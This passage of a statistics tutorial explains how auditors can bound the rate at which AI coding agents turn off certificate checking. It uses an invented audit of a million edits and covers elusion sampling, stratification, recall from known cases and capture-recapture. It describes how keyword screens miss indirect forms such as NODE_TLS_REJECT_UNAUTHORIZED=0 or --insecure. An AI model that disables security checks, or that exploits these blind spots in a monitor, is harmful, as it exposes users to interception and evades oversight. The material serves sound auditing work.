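To bound how often any of the 20 patterns occurs, auditors can treat them as a single pattern. If none of them appeared in a million edits, the count for this combined pattern is zero, so the bound on its rate is 3 per million. Adding the 20 separate bounds would give 60 per million, which is far too pessimistic because it assumes that all 20 rates are at their limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for this, since combining several of its bounds makes the result more pessimistic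 than the 5% level implies.

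## Bounding the cases the screen missed

The bound of 11.8 per million covers only cases that the screen can detect. If all 998,000 unflagged edits in the invented audit had turned off certificate checking, the bound would have been the same.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that verdicts on flagged items alone cannot put the upper limit on missed cases below the total number of unflagged items. Those verdicts can be the same whether none or all of the unflagged items are cases. Auditors who want a smaller upper limit must read some unflagged edits or make an assumption about the cases the screen missed.

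### Reading a sample of unflagged edits

Suppose the auditors draw 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged edits at random, judge them by the same written rule, and find no cases. The formula for a count of zero gives an upper bound of 0.299% on the share of unflagged edits that are cases, or about 2,985 edits. Adding the six known cases brings the bound for the whole corpus to about 2,990 cases per million edits, roughly 250 times the bound for detectable cases.

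This figure describes the million edits in the corpus, not the long-run rate at which agents produce cases, so only the missed cases need a confidence level. Because the auditors draw edits at random, the bound on this corpus holds even if the missed cases are all in a few repositories. It would not hold if the auditors picked 20 repositories and read 50 edits in each, since they could easily pick none of the repositories with missed cases.

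Lowering the total to 100 per million would take about 32,000 readings without a case, or more than 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Showing that the screen missed no more than six cases would take about 347,000 readings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of readings must grow in proportion to the number of unflagged items divided by the number of missed cases the auditors want to rule out. This is true even if the auditors use earlier verdicts to choose which edit to read next, provided that their method has to work for any corpus.

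Recall can be very poor even when only a small share of unflagged edits are cases. The 1,000 readings show that this share is at most 0.3%, but there could be as many as 2,991 cases, and finding 6 of them would be a recall of 0.2%.

If the readers mistakenly accept a single edit in the sample, the estimated number of missed cases becomes 998 and the upper bound about 4,700, so a second person should check any edit they accept. If the readers find no cases but would recognise only 90% of those present, the upper bound rises from 2,985 to about 3,320.

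### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones they must give the other side in a lawsuit. The court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* uses the term "null set" for the documents that a search does not return as relevant. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants proposed only that the two sides discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed documents were missing.

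Reading such a sample is called an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the null set also included documents that matched a search term but that reviewers had rejected. Auditors could copy this to check the readers as well as the screen. But the invented audit's 1,994 rejected edits are only 0.2% of its null set, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. Sampling them separately would make more sense.

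*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that some early legal reviews used samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is far too coarse for a rare pattern, since two percentage points of 998,000 edits is almost 20,000 edits. The margin assumes the worst case, in which about half the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 edits contained no cases, the exact upper bound would be 0.125%, which still allows about 1,245 missed edits.

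Recall is harder to estimate than elusion because only the relevant documents in a sample provide information about it. If 1% of documents are relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant ones. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than vendors imply. Such samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

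The test becomes unreliable if auditors repeat it until it succeeds. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which reviewers sample the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. If any is relevant, they retrain their search software on the sample and later draw another. Suppose 0.3% of unflagged edits are cases. A sample of 1,000 then has a 5% chance of containing none. If auditors respond to each failure by adding a keyword that catches no further cases and then sampling again, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five samples contains no cases.

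Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require auditors to fix the screen before they look at the sample. If the sample reveals missed cases, auditors may use them to improve the screen, but they must then test the new version on a fresh sample. They must also plan for repeated attempts in advance, for example by dividing the 5% error rate among them.

### Searching only where the pattern can occur

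The auditors can get a much lower bound from the same amount of reading if they know where cases can occur. If only edits to network client code can turn off certificate checks, every missed case is among the 18,000 such edits that the screen did not flag. If the auditors read 1,000 of these at random and find no cases, at most about 54 could remain, or 52 after allowing for the fact that they never read the same edit twice. The bound on the total is then about 60 per million, compared with 2,990 when the sample is drawn from all unflagged edits.

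The entire improvement depends on the assumption that these edits occur only in network code, which may be false. For example, an agent can turn off certificate checks for a whole Node.js program by setting the environment variable `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` to 0 in a deployment script, without editing the program's network code.

Random sampling is a weak test of the assumption, because even if we read 1,000 of the other 980,000 edits and found no cases, the 980,000 could still contain about 2,930. A broad search can examine all of them. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used one to check their count of Texas police crash reports that mention a pregnant person. They searched for 27 further terms, including "maternity" and "midwife", in 456,920 reports that their keyword screen had not flagged and that a classification model had given its lowest score. Two reports matched,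 and neither described a pregnancy. One of the 456,920 reports could still describe a pregnancy, but only if the officer used none of the screen's terms and none of the 27.

Auditors could likewise search the 980,000 edits for environment variables, settings and command-line options that affect certificates, such as `--insecure` in the download tool curl. They could also test the assumption against known cases from other sources. If 50 out of 50 are in network client code, then at least 94% of such cases are there, at 95% confidence. If even one is elsewhere, the assumption is false, and the auditors need to widen the definition of an opportunity and draw a new sample. Until they have better evidence, they should report the 60 per million together with its condition.

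### Sampling some edits more heavily than others

Auditors can avoid the assumption by dividing the unflagged edits into groups, called strata, and sampling the likelier ones more heavily. For each stratum, let *N* be the number of edits in it, *n* the number that people read, and *x* the number of cases they find. Then

estimated missed cases = sum of (*N* × *x* ÷ *n*)

where the sum runs over all strata. Suppose the auditors read 1,000 of the 18,000 unflagged network edits and find two cases, then read 1,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. The estimate is 18,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000 + 0 = 36 missed cases, so the screen's recall is about 6 ÷ 42, or 14%. If there really were 36 missed cases, 2,000 readings from all unflagged edits would find none about 93% of the time.

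A classifier can also define the strata. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on 1.7 million online comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not. They built a ten-keyword filter that caught only 33% of the toxic comments. It still classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, because most were harmless and it left them unflagged. The researchers then grouped the unflagged comments by a language model's toxicity score and sampled from each group. The best designs matched the precision of simple random sampling with up to 50% fewer readings, while the worst gave no reduction.

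In this design, people still judged every sampled comment, so a poor model would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. The most efficient plan, Neyman allocation, sets the number of readings in each stratum in proportion to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the stratum's size and *p* is the share of cases in it. Auditors don't know *p* beforehand, so Wei and colleagues first read a small pilot sample from each stratum. In their data, 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic. If the audit's unflagged edits included 36 cases, those cases would be about a thousand times rarer, and most pilot samples would contain none.

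Stratifying the sample can raise the upper limit even as it improves the estimate. Bayer and colleagues give an interval for weighted samples. When nobody finds a case, its one-sided upper limit is 3.0 times the largest number of edits that one reading represents. With 1,000 readings from each of the two strata, a reading outside network code represents 980 edits, so the limit is about 2,940 missed cases. If the auditors instead drew all 2,000 readings from the unflagged edits without stratifying, each reading would represent 499 edits and the limit would be about 1,500. Sampling network code heavily is a good way to find missed cases, but the limit then depends on the other edits, which are sampled more lightly.

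### Having a model read the unflagged items

Rafe and Das used a model as a second screen, so they could examine far more unflagged items than people could read. Their keyword screen flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 crash reports. They ran the model on all the flagged reports, and it classed 5,333 as describing a pregnancy. They also ran it on a random 499,306 of the unflagged reports, and it selected 45. People judged 42 of those and confirmed 14. Scaling up to all unflagged reports, they estimate that the keyword screen missed about 148 cases, which gives it a recall of 97.3%.

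Human readers alone would probably have learned little, because a random sample of 1,000 reports would have had about a 3% chance of containing one of the 14 confirmed cases among the 499,306 reports.

The estimate assumes that the model recognises every pregnancy the keywords missed. To check this, people read 1,446 more unflagged reports, including all 546 that the model had scored at 10% or above without selecting them. The readers confirmed no pregnancies and could not classify one report. Rafe and Das also calculated that if the model found only half the missed cases, the estimated number of misses would double to 296. The total would rise only from 5,467 to 5,615, because the keywords had caught most cases.

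The audit of certificate checks is more sensitive to such errors because it has six confirmed cases rather than thousands. Even a few cases that both the keywords and the model missed would change the result a great deal.

### Estimating recall from known cases

If auditors know the screen's recall, they can convert the rate of detectable cases into the rate of all cases:

total rate = detectable rate ÷ recall

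Suppose they have 50 known cases from bug reports, security advisories and developers' session logs, and the frozen screen flags 45 of them. The estimated recall is 90%, so the estimated total rate is 6 ÷ 0.9, or 6.7 per million. An upper bound requires a lower limit on recall. A table by Lewis and colleagues gives the exact one-sided 95% limit for 45 out of 50 as 0.801. Dividing 11.84 by 0.801 gives an upper bound of 14.8 per million.

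The bound of 14.8 per million is guaranteed only at the 90% level, because it combines two 95% limits and each can fail in 5% of audits. The Bonferroni correction restores 95% by allowing each limit a 2.5% error rate. The limit on detectable cases is then 13.06 per million and the limit on recall is 0.782. Dividing the first by the second gives a bound of 16.7 per million.

Auditors can use the same table to plan how many known cases they need. With 14, the screen has to flag every one to support a claim of 80% recall. With 22, it can miss one, and with 50 it can miss five. Using the minimum number is risky, since one wrong verdict on a known case can change the result. At 6 per million, a random sample would need more than eight million edits to include 50 cases, so auditors have to find them another way.

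Cases from elsewhere may be easier for the screen to detect than those in the corpus. Suppose that 40 of the 50 known cases turn off the check directly and 10 do so through a variable or a custom function. If the screen flags 39 of the direct cases and 6 of the indirect ones, its overall recall is 90%. But if half the cases in the corpus are indirect, its recall there is about 79%. The limit of 0.801 doesn't account for this difference, because its calculation assumes that the known cases are a random sample of the cases in the corpus.

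Planted cases have the same weakness. Auditors can insert as many disabled checks as they like into ordinary edits and count how many the screen flags, but they will tend to plant the forms they had in mind when they wrote the keyword list. It helps if someone who hasn't seen the list writes the planted edits, ideally by copying forms from real incidents. Even then, a very precise estimate of recall from 1,000 planted cases may be wrong for the cases the agents produce.

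### Comparing two screens

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Auditors can use the same method, called capture–recapture, with two screens.

Suppose a static analyser also scans the invented corpus, and people read everything it flags. They confirm five cases, four of which the keyword list had already found, so the audit now has seven different cases. The analyser found four of the keyword list's six, or two thirds. If it also finds two thirds of all cases, its five cases imply a total of 7.5:

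estimated total = cases found by A × cases found by B ÷ cases found by both = 6 × 5 ÷ 4 = 7.5

This suggests that the two screens together missed about half a case. The calculation assumes independence, meaning the analyser is equally likely to find a case whether or not the keyword list found it. This is seldom plausible for software screens, since both will probably find `verify=False` in a simple call and both may miss a hand-written function that accepts every certificate.

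Suppose a corpus has 10 easy cases, of which each screen finds 90%, and 10 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each screen then finds 10 cases on average, with 8.2 in common. The formula gives 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12 cases, although there are 20. The estimate is too low because some cases are easier to find than others, even though the screens work independently within each group. Rafe and Das cite a review that lists independent sources and equally detectable cases as the two assumptions that fail most often.

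If the screens tend to catch different forms of the pattern, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With so few cases, a single verdict can also change the estimate a lot. If the two screens had three cases in common instead of four, the estimate would be 10 rather than 7.5, and with none in common the method would give no estimate. It is therefore a poor basis for an upper bound. The seventh case is still useful because it proves that the keyword list missed at least one case.

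### Correcting for classifier error

When there are too many flagged items for people to read, auditors sometimes take the share of items that a classifier flags and correct it for the classifier's known error rates. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and widely used for medical tests. It requires the classifier's sensitivity (also called recall) and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag.

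Let *q* be the share of items that the classifier flags, *p* the true share of cases, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged items are the cases it catches plus the non-cases it flags by mistake:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the estimator:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This correction works well for common patterns. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 30% of files. The corrected share is (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 29.4%. If the specificity were really 94%, the corrected share would barely change, to 28.6%.

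For rare patterns, the same small error makes the result unreliable. The invented audit's screen flagged 0.2% of a million edits. If its sensitivity is 90% and the auditors estimate its specificity at 99.9%, the formula gives about 1,100 cases per million. At 99.8% it gives zero, and at 99.7% it gives a negative number, which Bayer and colleagues replace with zero. To estimate the rate to within a few cases per million, the auditors would have to know the specificity to within a few parts per million.

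Rafe and Das faced this problem because only about one crash report in a thousand described a pregnancy. People checked 174 of the flagged reports and found no false positives by the model. Even if all 174 had been non-cases, the model's false-positive rate could still have been as high as 1.7%. Across all five million reports, that rate would produce about 86,000 false positives, some sixteen times the estimated number of real cases.

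They therefore applied the correction only to the 6,840 reports that the keywords had flagged. The model classed 78% of these as describing a pregnancy, which left about 1,500 non-cases, so a false-positive rate of 1.7% would add only about 25 false cases. They used the sample of unflagged reports to estimate the missed cases, then added this estimate to the corrected count.

In the invented audit, people read every flagged edit and removed the false positives, so the estimate doesn't need correcting for them. With a specificity of 1, the formula becomes *p* = *q* ÷ *Se*, where *q* is now the share of all edits that were confirmed as cases and *Se* is the screen's sensitivity, or recall.

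Reusing error rates from an earlier corpus saves work, but Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that the estimate then depends on which property of the classifier auditors assume has stayed the same. Suppose the screen flags 4,000 of next year's million edits instead of 2,000. If its precision is still 0.3%, 12 of the flagged edits are cases. If its sensitivity is still 90% and it still flags the same share of non-cases, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives more than 2,200 cases among the million edits. Auditors can't tell from the number of flags which estimate is right. The agents may be turning off far more checks, or they may be writing more harmless code that contains the word `verify`, and someone has to read a sample of the new flagged edits to find out.

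### The combined bound

The limits of 2,990 and 60 describe the million edits that the auditors collected, while 14.8 describes the long-run rate. To compare the methods, the auditors need to put them all on the same footing. For the long-run rate, the number of flagged cases is uncertain too, so the samples of unflagged edits also involve two limits that can fail. Allowing each a 2.5% error rate gives these joint 95% bounds, if edits are independent:

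| Evidence about missed cases | Main assumption | Bound per million edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The screen misses nothing | 11.8 |
| 45 of 50 known cases flagged | Known cases are as easy to detect as the rest | 16.7 |
| 1,000 readings without a case, from unflagged network edits | Cases occur only in network client code | 79 |
| 1,000 readings without a case, from all unflagged edits | Readers recognise every case | 3,690 |

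Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari let auditors split the error rate unequally, provided that the shares add up to the total and the auditors choose them in advance. In the last row, nearly all of the bound comes from the unflagged edits, so it makes sense to give them most of the 5%. Giving 4.9% to the unflagged edits and 0.1% to the flagged ones lowers the bound from 3,690 to about 3,020.

Splitting is also cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the two limits never fail in the same audit. Bayer and colleagues instead combine the uncertainties by melding. A computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and takes the limit from the distribution of results. For six cases and a recall of 45 out of 50, melding gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 13.5 per million, compared with 16.7 from splitting. Its error rate stayed at or below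 the stated level in their simulations, but they don't prove that it always does. The 16.7 bound is guaranteed because the two limits behind it are exact. Neither method corrects for known cases that are unusually easy to detect.

Reading a random sample of unflagged edits can partly check the estimate from known cases. If the screen had missed 54 of the network edits, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so finding none is good evidence against a failure on that scale. But if the screen had missed only three, the sample would include none of them about 84% of the time. A sample of this size can therefore reveal that a screen catches only a tenth of the cases, but it can't confirm that a screen catches 80%.
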